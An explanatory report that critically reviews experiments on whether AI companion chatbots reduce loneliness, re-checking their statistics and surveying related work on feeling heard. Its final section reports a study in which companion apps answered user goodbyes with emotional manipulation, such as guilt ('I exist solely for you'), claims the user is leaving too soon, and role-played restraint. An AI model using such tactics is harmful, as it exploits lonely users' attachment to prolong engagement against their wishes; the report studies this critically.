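# De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on AI companions and loneliness

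## The question, the paper, and what chats and app reviews show

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner and to give emotional support, such as Replika, Chai or the Chinese service XiaoIce. The term excludes general assistants such as ChatGPT and Siri. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked whether talking to an AI companion makes people less lonely. In a series of online experiments, they found that it does, at least temporarily, and by about as much as fifteen minutes with a stranger. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite this result among the evidence of benefit in *Living with AI Companions*, although their own year-long study suggests the opposite.

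### Momentary and lasting loneliness

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one has less social connection than one wants, so someone with plenty of friends can feel lonely because the friendships fall short of what they hoped for, and someone who lives alone may not feel lonely. *A Moment Versus a Lifetime*, a study of how people experience loneliness, compares the feeling to hunger or pain because it pushes a person to reconnect with others and normally fades once they have. Psychologists call loneliness that does not fade "chronic", though they disagree about how long it has to last (an early definition required two years). *Construction and Validation of a Scale to Measure Loneliness and Isolation* puts chronic loneliness at roughly 15–30% of people and occasional loneliness at roughly 60–80%.

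De Freitas and colleagues measured momentary loneliness, meaning how lonely a person feels right now. They adapted the three-item UCLA scale, a short questionnaire that normally asks how often people feel left out, feel isolated and lack companionship. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes the usual scoring, in which respondents answer each question from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), for a total between 3 and 9. That version measures loneliness as a general condition, and some researchers add a separate question to measure the momentary feeling too. De Freitas and colleagues instead had participants rate statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale, in most of the experiments both before and after a conversation. The adaptation makes sense because answers to a "how often" question would hardly change over fifteen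 minutes. However, a drop of several points shows only that participants felt less lonely at that moment, and doesn't show whether their chronic loneliness changed.

### The displacement worry

Displacement is the claim that the time and feeling people put into AI companions replace human relationships and leave users more isolated. In its simplest version, chatbots take up time and attention that users would otherwise give to friends. Zhang and colleagues add that a chatbot may not supply the reciprocity and shared experience that make human relationships good for people. Stefano Puntoni, a coauthor of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, also raised the possibility in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, asking whether people might stop seeking out others "because they are so comfortable" with the machines.

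The psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) raises a version of the worry that is harder to answer. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, an essay for the New Yorker, he argues that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they do not recognize. If loneliness, like hunger, prompts people to seek what they lack, by phoning an old friend or patching up a quarrel, then a product that removes the feeling without supplying the friend also removes the reason to call. On this view, the better an AI companion relieves loneliness, the more harm it does, much as a painkiller can lead a patient to walk on a sprained ankle.

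Bloom's version of displacement predicts that AI companions will reduce loneliness, so that finding alone does not count against displacement. It would if the relief lasted and the user's contact with other people held steady. Relief that wears off by morning gives the user a reason to go back to the chatbot and leaves chronic loneliness unchanged. Contact with other people needs its own measurement. Zhang and colleagues recorded the hours people spend with others in person, and Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tracked the number of dinners people eat alone. None of the six studies in De Freitas and colleagues' working paper measures contact with other people.

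### From a Replika case to a journal article

The project grew out of a teaching case. In 2022 De Freitas, a psychologist who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, wrote *Replika AI: Monetizing a Chatbot* with Nicole Tempest Keller. According to the Harvard Business School listing, it concerns how Replika's cofounder and chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, should make money from the app. De Freitas and colleagues recount that the chief executive and the company's investors all suggested in an interview that people used Replika because they were lonely, and that it helped. The hypothesis came from people with a financial interest in it, which is a good reason to test it independently. De Freitas then built a chatbot on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, instructed it to be friendly and caring, and talked to it for fifteen minutes a day. "You feel the chatbot understands where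 you're coming from," De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

De Freitas's coauthors are Puntoni, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp, former members of De Freitas's laboratory who cofounded Marsdata Academic, a research outfit in Ankara. Harvard Business School paid for part of the work, and the authors declared no conflicts of interest.

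The paper exists in two versions, which number the studies differently. The 2024 working paper has six studies, and the 2026 article in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, has five. From here on, this report uses the working paper's numbering, in which the studies line up as follows.

| Working paper | What the authors did | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Searched Cleverbot conversations for loneliness | Absent from the abstract |
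| Study 2 | Searched App Store reviews for loneliness | Study 1 |
| Study 3 | Compared a chatbot with a person, YouTube and doing nothing | Study 2 |
| Study 4 | Had people use a chatbot daily for a week | Study 3 |
| Study 5 | Tested whether feeling heard explains the effect | Study 4 |
| Study 6 | Repeated the basic test, asking about loneliness only afterwards | Study 5 takes its place as the robustness check and adds a comparison with journaling |

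De Freitas and colleagues also narrowed their claims between the versions, and the newer wording fits the measurements better. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that the chatbot reduced loneliness over the course of a week. In the 2026 abstract, they described "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". De Freitas had already told the Harvard Gazette in *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) that short daily conversations help "at least temporarily".

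### Study 1: loneliness in Cleverbot conversations

Before running any experiments, the authors looked for signs that lonely people use these apps. Cleverbot, one of the oldest chatbots of its kind, opened in 2008 and builds its replies from messages that earlier users typed. Its chief executive gave the researchers two days of English-language conversations from the United States and Canada, one in September 2021 and one in February 2022, but would not release more for fear that competitors might train models on the data. The authors treated any silence of 30 minutes as the end of a conversation, which gave them 3,201 conversations by 2,650 users.

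A keyword list misses many of the ways people express loneliness. So De Freitas and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, which means they trained it further on examples of one task, in this case recognizing loneliness. They used a keyword list to find 90 conversations that touched on loneliness and sampled 90 that did not. They then split the conversations into pairs of a chatbot message and the user's reply, and labelled every pair by hand. Only 181 pairs expressed loneliness, while 6,153 did not. They had GPT-4 write 182 more examples of loneliness, checked them, trained the model on 80% of the whole set and tested it on the rest.

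The model reached an F1 score of 0.92 on the test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P), the share of flagged messages that express loneliness, and recall (R), the share of lonely messages that the model flags. It equals 2PR/(P + R), ranges from 0 to 1, and is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 94% of these pairs.

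De Freitas and colleagues then ran the model on all the conversations and read the pairs it flagged. They confirmed 221 of 250, which came from 156 conversations, or 4.9% of the total. One user told Cleverbot, "I've never had a friend before I met you." Nobody read the many messages the model did not flag, so its recall on the full data is unknown. They treat the percentage as an underestimate of how many users are lonely, which is reasonable because most lonely people do not say that they are.

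The lonely conversations were also about twice as long, averaging 34 minutes against 18 and 99 turns against 48. Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, was 0.59 for minutes and 0.89 for turns; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted longer conversations, reasoning that lonely people have a greater need to talk.

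The lonely conversations may have been longer because of how they were identified. A conversation counted as lonely if it contained at least one lonely message, and a long conversation has more chances to contain one. Suppose every message had the same small probability of mentioning loneliness, no matter who wrote it. A conversation's chance of being flagged would then be roughly proportional to its length. Turn counts in the other conversations have a mean of 48 and a median of 30, which is roughly the shape of an exponential distribution. Weighting an exponential distribution by length doubles its mean, so the flagged conversations would have a mean of about 96 turns and a median of about 81. The actual figures were 99 and 78.5. The counting rule could therefore produce the whole difference, which makes it hard to conclude from the difference that loneliness keeps people talking.

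Some people who chat with Cleverbot are lonely and tell it so. De Freitas and colleagues take this to suggest that people use such apps to relieve loneliness. That may well be true, but nobody asked these users why they used it or how they felt afterwards.

### Study 2: loneliness in App Store reviews

Reviews are a little more relevant to that second question, because people write them after using an app. In early 2024, De Freitas and colleagues collected App Store reviews of five companion apps and, for comparison, of ChatGPT. Replika, Chai and iGirl were the most popular results in a search for "AI companion". They added SimSimi because it came from outside the United States, and Cleverbot because of its age. They used a second fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B (F1 0.88) to identify the reviews that mentioned loneliness.

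| App | Reviews | Share mentioning loneliness | Mean stars, loneliness mentioned | Mean stars, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 14,440 | 19.5% | 4.73 | 3.96 |
| iGirl | 1,560 | 5.4% | 4.62 | 4.01 |
| SimSimi | 13,880 | 4.0% | 4.65 | 3.78 |
| Chai | 6,528 | 1.7% | 4.32 | 3.56 |
| Cleverbot | 1,911 | 1.4% | 4.08 | 2.98 |
| ChatGPT | 8,627 | 0.4% | 4.83 | 4.10 |

Almost one Replika review in five mentions loneliness, and for every app, the reviews that mention it have higher star ratings than those that don't. A separate sentiment model classified 89% of Replika's loneliness reviews as positive, compared with 64% of the other Replika reviews. The researchers also searched for phrases such as "felt understood" and "listened to", and found them in 22% of the Replika reviews that mention loneliness, compared with 6.5% of all Replika reviews, which first suggested to them that feeling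 heard might matter.

None of this shows that the apps made anyone less lonely. People decide for themselves whether to write a review, and someone who tried Replika, felt worse and deleted it has little reason to write one. There could be many such people, since companion apps have "high long-run churn", meaning that many users eventually leave, according to the Harvard Business School abstract of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a later working paper by De Freitas and two of the same coauthors. Lonely people may also be easier to please. One Cleverbot reviewer wrote, "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun". Much of the gap between Replika and ChatGPT is probably due to marketing, since Replika is advertised as a friend who cares, which attracts people who want one. ChatGPT has the highest average rating among reviews that mention loneliness, but that average is based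 on only 35 reviews.

De Freitas and colleagues also found that, among the five companion apps, those whose reviews mention loneliness more often have higher overall ratings. The two rankings match perfectly (a Spearman rank correlation of 1, p = .017), but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because there are so few apps. Five apps can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match, in the same or reverse order, would occur by chance 2 times in 120, or .017, the smallest p-value possible with five apps. The result also depends on leaving out ChatGPT, which the researchers excluded because it is not a companion app. That choice is defensible, but including ChatGPT lowers the correlation to about 0.43, which is far from significant with six apps. The apps also differ in much besides loneliness, including whether they use generative AI at all.

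De Freitas and colleagues caution in the working paper that there is "no evidence of causality" in the ratings. De Freitas was less careful in a newspaper essay carried by To Vima, where he takes the same correlation to mean that people who used the apps to relieve loneliness got more out of them. He also puts ChatGPT's share of loneliness reviews at 4%, ten times the working paper's figure. He calls the fear that companions will turn people into "shut-ins" reasonable, but replies that any debate should take the reduction in loneliness into account. That reply does little to answer Bloom's version of the worry, because a user who had drifted away from friends and no longer minded would also give Replika five stars.

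## Fifteen-minute experiments: a chatbot against a person, YouTube, journaling and doing nothing

Star ratings mix up what an app does to people with what sort of people choose it. An experiment can separate the two, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. For Study 3, which ran from April 5 to 7, 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They assigned each person at random to spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways:

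- chatting by text with a chatbot
- chatting with the same chatbot, which the researchers presented as a person
- chatting with another participant
- using YouTube however they liked
- doing nothing, with no device, person or pet for company

The researchers chose YouTube after asking 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness. People named social media and YouTube most often, and nobody mentioned an AI companion.

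The chatbot, Jessie, ran on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. In its instructions, the researchers described it as "creative, interesting, very talkative" and able to talk for hours. They did not instruct a chatbot to be caring until the later studies. To help Jessie pass for a person, they gave it the last 40 messages to keep it from contradicting itself, made longer replies take longer to arrive, and displayed a notice that Jessie was writing. People assigned to a chatbot also saw a waiting screen for 10 to 20 seconds, because people in the human condition had to wait for a partner.

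Everyone rated their loneliness on the adapted UCLA scale just before and just after the fifteen minutes. The researchers asked them to avoid any other social activity during that time. This kept other social contact from affecting the ratings, but it also ruled out phoning a friend. The experiment therefore could not show whether a chatbot makes lonely people less likely to contact others, as Bloom worries.

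| Condition | People analysed | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | < .001 |
| Person | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | .017 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.70 | 32.83 | −9.87 | .008 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | .064 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | .006 |

Loneliness fell in all three groups that had a conversation. The effects were small by the usual standard, with a Cohen's d of 0.25 for the chatbot and 0.24 for the person. The drop among people who watched YouTube just missed the conventional significance threshold of .05, and people who did nothing became lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that a chatbot relieves loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person", and more than YouTube does.

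### Is the chatbot as good as a person, and better than YouTube?

Each p-value in the table tests the change within one group, but the conclusion is about differences between groups. A significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in another do not show that the first drop is larger. The note to the paper's results figure mentions tests between independent groups, but the text gives no numbers for them.

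The published means and t-values are enough for a rough check. The calculation that follows is not from the paper. In a test of before against after, t is the average change divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the average would vary from sample to sample). Dividing the change by t therefore recovers the standard error:

- Chatbot: 6.76 / 3.85 = 1.76
- Person: 7.11 / 2.48 = 2.87

The standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(1.76² + 2.87²), or 3.36. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The same steps give the other rows.

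| Comparison | Difference in relief, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot minus person | −0.4 | −7.0 to 6.3 |
| Chatbot minus YouTube | 3.7 | −1.0 to 8.4 |
| Person minus YouTube | 4.0 | −2.5 to 10.6 |
| Chatbot minus doing nothing | 11.7 | 6.8 to 16.5 |

The best estimate is that the chatbot and the person did equally well, but the interval is wide. It runs from the person giving seven points more relief than the chatbot, which would make the person about twice as effective, to the chatbot giving six points more. "No detectable difference" would be a fair description, but "on par" is a stronger claim and needs a larger sample to support it. With changes this variable, estimating the difference to within three points either way would take about 230 people in each group.

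The estimate favors the chatbot over YouTube, but the interval includes zero. These figures don't show a clear difference between talking to a person and watching YouTube either, so the experiment is poorly suited to showing that a chatbot is as good as a person.

The chatbot had a clear advantage only over doing nothing, and 4.9 points of that 11.7-point advantage came from people getting lonelier as they sat alone for fifteen minutes without a phone. Few people spend a lonely evening that way. Watching YouTube is closer to what they would otherwise do, so it is a more useful comparison, but the chatbot's advantage over it is less certain.

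The Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that the companion also did better than video games and social media. The working paper tested neither.

### From 601 participants to 227

The five groups in the analysis total 227 people. Most of the losses came from a comprehension question after the fifteen minutes, and the researchers excluded the 305 people who failed it. About three quarters of those had answered "Neither of the above is true" when the expected answer was that they had first predicted their feelings and then reported them. Their answer was understandable and may not have been a mistake, because participants had reported their current loneliness both before and after. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused the confusion.

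Excluding people after the treatment is risky, because the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable. De Freitas and colleagues report that they repeated the analysis without these exclusions and every result stayed significant and in the same direction. This mostly resolves the concern for the changes within each group. It may also strengthen the claim about YouTube, because if the 3.7-point gap held up in a sample twice as large, its interval would run from about 0.4 to 7 points and would no longer include zero.

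Chance alone did not decide who talked to a person. The software gave participants in the human condition one minute to find a partner, and anyone still waiting after that went to the chatbot posing as a person, though whether someone else logged on in that minute probably has little to do with loneliness. The 46 people who did talk to a person were also talking to other participants. If one bad conversation left both people lonelier, their scores are not independent, and the interval above is too narrow.

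De Freitas and colleagues included the disguised chatbot to test whether it matters that people believe they are talking to a human. Only 37% believed it, and the researchers analysed only those 32 people, as planned. They had doubled recruitment for the condition because they expected many people to see through the disguise. The believers had the largest drop in loneliness of any group, 9.87 points. But people whose conversations went well have more reason to think they were talking to a human, so selecting the believers may also select the good conversations. The believers were also the loneliest group at the start.

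The starting scores ranged from 32 to 43, a wide spread when the changes are in single digits. A group that starts unusually high by chance will tend to score lower on a second measurement, whatever it does in between. This makes the increase among people who did nothing more convincing, since they started at 41 and still went up, but it makes the other comparisons a little less convincing.

### The person was a stranger

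The human partner was another Mechanical Turk worker, paid three dollars to take part. The researchers had instructed Jessie to be interesting and talkative, but they gave this partner no such instruction. For many people, typing to a stranger for fifteen minutes is a poor substitute for talking to someone they know.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, accurately describes the comparison as one with a "human stranger", but others tend to drop that qualification. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor who commented on the study for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, described the relief as "on par with human interactions". The worry that chatbots will displace people is mainly about friends, partners and relatives, none of whom took part. In a two-week trial described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*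 (2026), texting an unfamiliar student eased loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, so even whether a chatbot matches a stranger may depend on the setting.

### People expected less relief than they got

Before the fifteen minutes, participants also predicted how they would feel afterwards, on a scale from "definitely less" lonely to "definitely more". Afterwards, they rated how they actually felt on the same scale. De Freitas and colleagues averaged each rating with the reversed score from a matching question about feeling connected. Lower scores mean less loneliness, and 50 is the midpoint between less and more.

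| Condition | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 43.56 | 34.46 |
| Person | 36.32 | 32.91 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 37.72 | 25.64 |
| YouTube | 45.05 | 36.81 |
| Doing nothing | 61.18 | 63.71 |

People expected a chatbot to help somewhat, and it helped more than they expected. They expected much more from a person, who helped about as much as they expected. The expected gap between chatbot and person was seven points, and the actual gap was less than two. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people who expect little from AI companions may never try them and so miss out on the relief. The same results could trouble someone who worries that chatbots will displace human company. If people now choose human company partly because they expect it to help more, learning that a chatbot helps about as much removes one of their reasons.

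However, people underestimated how much YouTube would help by almost as much, 8.2 points against 9.1 for the chatbot. The paper's abstract reports the underestimate only for the chatbot. Perhaps people underestimate how much better they will feel after fifteen minutes of anything pleasant, and the finding has little to do with attitudes to AI. De Freitas and colleagues replicated the underestimate for chatbots in a supplementary study, which shows that the effect is real but doesn't establish that it is specific to chatbots.

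Answers to this question also weaken the claim that the chatbot beats YouTube. When participants said directly whether they felt more or less lonely, the YouTube group was only about two points behind the chatbot group. De Freitas and colleagues write that YouTube "does not actually change" people's loneliness, but the drop was 3.07 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 6.3, so the effect is unclear.

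### Asking about loneliness only afterwards

Asking people about loneliness before the conversation could itself affect the result. Someone who has just rated the statement "I feel left out" may start the conversation thinking about loneliness, unlike an ordinary user, and may then notice an improvement or feel obliged to report one. De Freitas and colleagues defend asking beforehand as standard practice in loneliness research. It lets them compare each person's loneliness before and after, which makes the estimate more precise, and check whether the groups started out alike. But they accept that it could have contributed to the drop in loneliness.

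They tested this in Study 6, run on May 23, 2024 with participants from CloudResearch Connect, another recruitment service. They recruited 776 people, excluded 63 for failing a comprehension question, and asked the remaining 713 about loneliness only after the conversation. Half of the participants talked to a newer version of Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and was instructed to be caring and friendly. The others talked to a chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

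Average loneliness afterwards was 25.62 with the companion and 36.91 with the restricted chatbot (d = 0.40), a difference of 11.3 points (95% interval about 7 to 15, calculated as before). In Study 5, where participants used the same two chatbots but rated their loneliness both before and after, the difference afterwards was 9.6 points, so asking beforehand does not seem to have inflated the effect.

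Fifteen minutes with the restricted chatbot, which refuses to chat, probably left people about as lonely as they were before. Participants in Study 5, who came from the same recruitment service, had average loneliness scores of about 36 to 37 before they talked to anything. Any loneliness the restricted chatbot caused therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the companion's advantage over it.

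Study 6 is the working paper's strongest single-session evidence that the companion makes people feel less lonely. It has three times as many participants as the Study 3 analysis and far fewer exclusions. But it has no human or YouTube condition, so it adds no evidence about either. Participants may also have reported feeling less lonely out of politeness. They had just spent fifteen minutes with a friendly companion, and could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find when they were asked about loneliness.

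### Journaling, self-disclosure and distraction

Even if the relief is real, it might have little to do with companionship. Putting feelings into words may help even if nobody reads them, and so may any distraction from loneliness. For the journal version, De Freitas and colleagues added a comparison with journaling, which involves self-disclosure but no reply. Watching YouTube provides distraction without self-disclosure.

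At a Sasin research seminar in October 2025, De Freitas and colleagues reported that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than either activity. In the journal abstract, they conclude that self-disclosure and distraction "alone do not explain" the effect, so both could still contribute. De Freitas's 2026 summary also ranks journaling below the companion, but without giving the size of the difference. That size matters because if journaling gave people most of the relief, a notebook would be a cheap alternative that doesn't raise concerns about replacing friends.

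If a chatbot reduces loneliness more than journaling does, it must offer something that writing for oneself does not, most obviously a response. But a conversation is also easier to keep up for fifteen minutes than a journal, and probably more fun. Comparing the chatbot with journaling or YouTube can't show whether a lively exchange with something that answers but doesn't seem to care would work as well.

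### Percentages that look like points

De Freitas gave much larger numbers in the essay he wrote for the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima carried. He wrote that talking to the companion lowers loneliness by 20 "percentage points" and talking to a person lowers it by 19. These are relative changes, which the essay labels as percentage points throughout. With the companion, loneliness fell 6.76 points from a starting score of 33.51, or 20%. Readers who have just learned that participants rated their loneliness on a scale up to 100 will naturally think it fell 20 points on that scale.

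| Group | "Percentage points" in the essay | Before | After | Actual drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, chatbot | 20 | 33.51 | 26.75 | 6.8 |
| Study 3, person | 19 | 38.40 | 31.29 | 7.1 |
| Study 4, chatbot, average session | 16 | 36.64 | 30.74 | 5.9 |
| Study 5, AI companion | 24 | 36.26 | 27.53 | 8.7 |
| Study 5, general assistant | 6 | 35.80 | 33.70 | 2.1 |

The mislabelling makes the effects look about three times as large as they were. Using relative changes also reverses the order of the chatbot and the person. The person produced a slightly larger drop in points, but that group started out lonelier, so its drop is a smaller percentage. The difference is far too small to matter either way. UX Tigers, the website of the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, put the benefit at about 7 scale points and concluded that AI companions reduce loneliness "but not by a huge amount".

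## Why the chatbot helped: the experiment on feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues compared Jessie with two chatbots that answered without warmth, to find out whether any reply relieves loneliness or only one that seems caring. In Study 5, which ran on May 16, 2024, they recruited 1,479 people through CloudResearch Connect, randomly assigned each to spend fifteen minutes with one of the three chatbots, and analysed data from the 1,381 who passed the comprehension questions.

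De Freitas and colleagues expected the chatbot's effect on loneliness to depend mainly on feeling heard, the sense that the other party understands you and receives what you say with attention, empathy and respect. They reasoned that a lack of emotional support is one of the main sources of loneliness, and an earlier trial had found that four weeks of short, empathetic phone calls made people less lonely. Replika's makers already advertised the app as "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you".

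All three chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed mostly in their instructions. The researchers used the caring companion (Jessie) and the restricted chatbot again in Study 6. The third, an assistant, would help with any topic, but in formal, concise language and without emotional responses.

Participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to the chatbot. They then rated three statements about how heard they had felt, such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and five about how well the chatbot had performed, such as "The chatbot was able to keep track of context". All the scales ran to 100.

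| Chatbot | People | Fall in loneliness | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 492 | 8.73 | 70.63 | 82.25 |
| Assistant | 441 | 2.10 | 24.85 | 68.92 |
| Restricted chatbot | 448 | −0.51 | 11.51 | 51.17 |

The companion beat the assistant by 6.6 points (95% interval about 4.4 to 8.9, calculated as for Study 3). This advantage is much more certain than the one over YouTube, so fifteen minutes of getting answers is not enough to produce most of the relief.

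The assistant still did slightly better than the restricted chatbot, by 2.6 points, with an interval from just above zero to about 5. De Freitas and colleagues infer that even AI assistants may relieve loneliness somewhat. But they had told this assistant to avoid personal interaction, so it is probably a poor guide to ChatGPT, which will chat about a bad day if someone brings it up.

### How much of the relief runs through feeling heard

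Mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect occurs through a measured intermediate variable. It multiplies how much the treatment changes that variable by how strongly the variable is associated with the outcome among people who received the same treatment.

People who used the companion scored 59.1 points higher on feeling heard than people who used the restricted chatbot. Among people who used the same chatbot and gave it the same performance rating, each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.133 points more relief. Multiplying 59.1 by 0.133 gives 7.86 points of the companion's total 9.24-point advantage in relief. The other estimates work the same way.

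| Companion compared with | Intermediate variable | Gap in ratings | Relief per point | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted chatbot | Feeling heard | 59.1 | 0.133 | 7.86 |
| Restricted chatbot | Performance | 31.1 | 0.087 | 2.70 |
| Assistant | Feeling heard | 45.8 | 0.133 | 6.08 |
| Assistant | Performance | 13.3 | 0.087 | 1.16 |

The working paper's text appears to swap the two performance effects, giving 1.16 for the restricted chatbot and 2.70 for the assistant. The model has a single figure for relief per point of performance, so the larger gap in ratings must produce the larger effect. Both effects imply a figure of 0.087 in the order shown here, but 0.037 and 0.203 in the printed order.

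De Freitas and colleagues write that feeling heard mattered more than six times as much as performance in one comparison and more than twice as much in the other. Once the error is corrected, the ratios are about three for the restricted chatbot and five for the assistant, so feeling heard still mattered more than performance in both comparisons.

Together, the two variables account for slightly more than the whole effect (10.6 points against 9.2 for the restricted chatbot). The excess is small compared with the uncertainty, since the interval for feeling heard alone runs from 4.8 to 11 points. So on this model, no part of the effect remains to be explained by anything else.

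Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's effect on loneliness than performance did, largely because of how the researchers built the chatbots. They made the assistant unemotional but still competent, so the companion scored 46 points higher on feeling heard and only 13 points higher on performance. Each additional point on feeling heard was associated with only about one and a half times as much relief as each additional point on performance. If the researchers had compared the companion with an equally caring chatbot that kept losing track of the conversation, performance would presumably have accounted for more of the effect.

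### Why this falls short of proof

The researchers randomly assigned who talked to Jessie, but not how heard each person felt. The 0.133 comes from comparing people who felt more heard with people who felt less heard, and those people may differ in other ways. Someone in a good mood may rate the chatbot generously and also report feeling less lonely. Someone who simply enjoyed the chat may do the same, and the researchers did not include enjoyment in the model.

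Feeling less lonely could also have led participants to report feeling more heard. They answered the loneliness questions before the questions about feeling heard, so a person who had just reported feeling better might have given the chatbot credit for it.

The chatbots differed in more than warmth. The companion was called Jessie, while the assistant and the restricted chatbot were called "AI assistant". People waiting for a reply saw that Jessie was writing if they had the companion, or that the system was processing their request if they had one of the other two. Every message from those two also carried a notice that an AI system had generated it. Any of these cues could have made the companion seem more like company.

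Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the companion as a whole relieves loneliness more than an unemotional chatbot built on the same model. De Freitas goes further in the notes to the 2026 paper on attachment, calling feeling heard "the primary psychological mechanism". That is plausible, but showing it would take an experiment that changes how heard people feel without changing the rest of the conversation.

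### Do people feel less heard when they know it is an AI?

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives and sent each of them a reply written by either Microsoft's Bing Chat or a person. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of who people believed had written them, they varied the author label independently, so some people were told the wrong author. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Outside raters found that the AI kept to emotional support, while people were quicker to offer practical suggestions.

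The two effects can cancel out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and by a person, according to the summary of that experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same penalty across nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. Ratings fell even when participants only suspected that an AI had helped the supposed human author. The penalty came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care, the kind companion apps give.

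The penalty for an AI label may not be large, though. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labelled as human as more empathic than advice labelled as AI (Cohen's d = 0.27). Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found only limited evidence of any penalty in two experiments on relationship advice, with 641 and 500 participants. In the larger one, the label had no significant effect on any rating, and participants rated AI-written advice as showing a better grasp of the other person's feelings whatever the label (d = 0.50). But their participants were judging advice to someone else, and people who have just described their own troubles may care more about who is answering.

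A label also has to contain new information to have an effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain notice that the system was an AI had no significant effect on how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

These results make it unlikely that the notices on the assistant's messages explain much of the gap in feeling heard in Study 5. The gap's d was 1.93, about seven times the effect in the medical study, and the participants knew they were using a chatbot anyway. The results also suggest that the relief does not depend on deceiving participants. If an AI label lowered feeling heard by a d of 0.27, that would be about 6 points on Study 5's scale. At 0.133 points of relief per point of feeling heard, relief would fall by less than one point. This conversion is rough because it borrows a figure from medical advice and assumes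 the mediation model is correct.

None of these experiments measured loneliness. The disguised chatbot in Study 3 could have connected the two lines of work, but the researchers analysed only the few people who believed the disguise.

Knowing that a listener is an AI may matter more before a conversation than during it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between truthfully labelled human and AI replies. People chose the human replies more often, yet rated the AI ones as better at making them feel heard. Participants rated AI replies only when they had chosen an AI, which probably raised those ratings. Still, the pattern resembles Study 3, in which people got more from a chatbot than they expected.

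### From a caring prompt to a commercial app

Jessie was caring because De Freitas and colleagues instructed it to be, and they had no reason to keep anyone talking after the fifteen minutes. They warn in the working paper that apps "optimized for other purposes" might not relieve loneliness in the same way. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, all of which reward longer use.

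De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 answers and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
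|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), hints of something worth staying for, and role-played physical restraint. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation; including it lowers the figure to 31%.

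No real users were saying goodbye in these exchanges, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". In the datasets the researchers checked, only 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations contained a farewell. If those rates hold on the five commercial apps, users would get a manipulative reply to a goodbye in roughly 4 to 9% of conversations. Heavier users would get more of them, because people say goodbye more often in long conversations.

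It is also unclear how far the companies intended this behavior. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters. A character may be clingy because its creator wrote it that way. Flourish at least shows that a companion can let people leave without trying to keep them.

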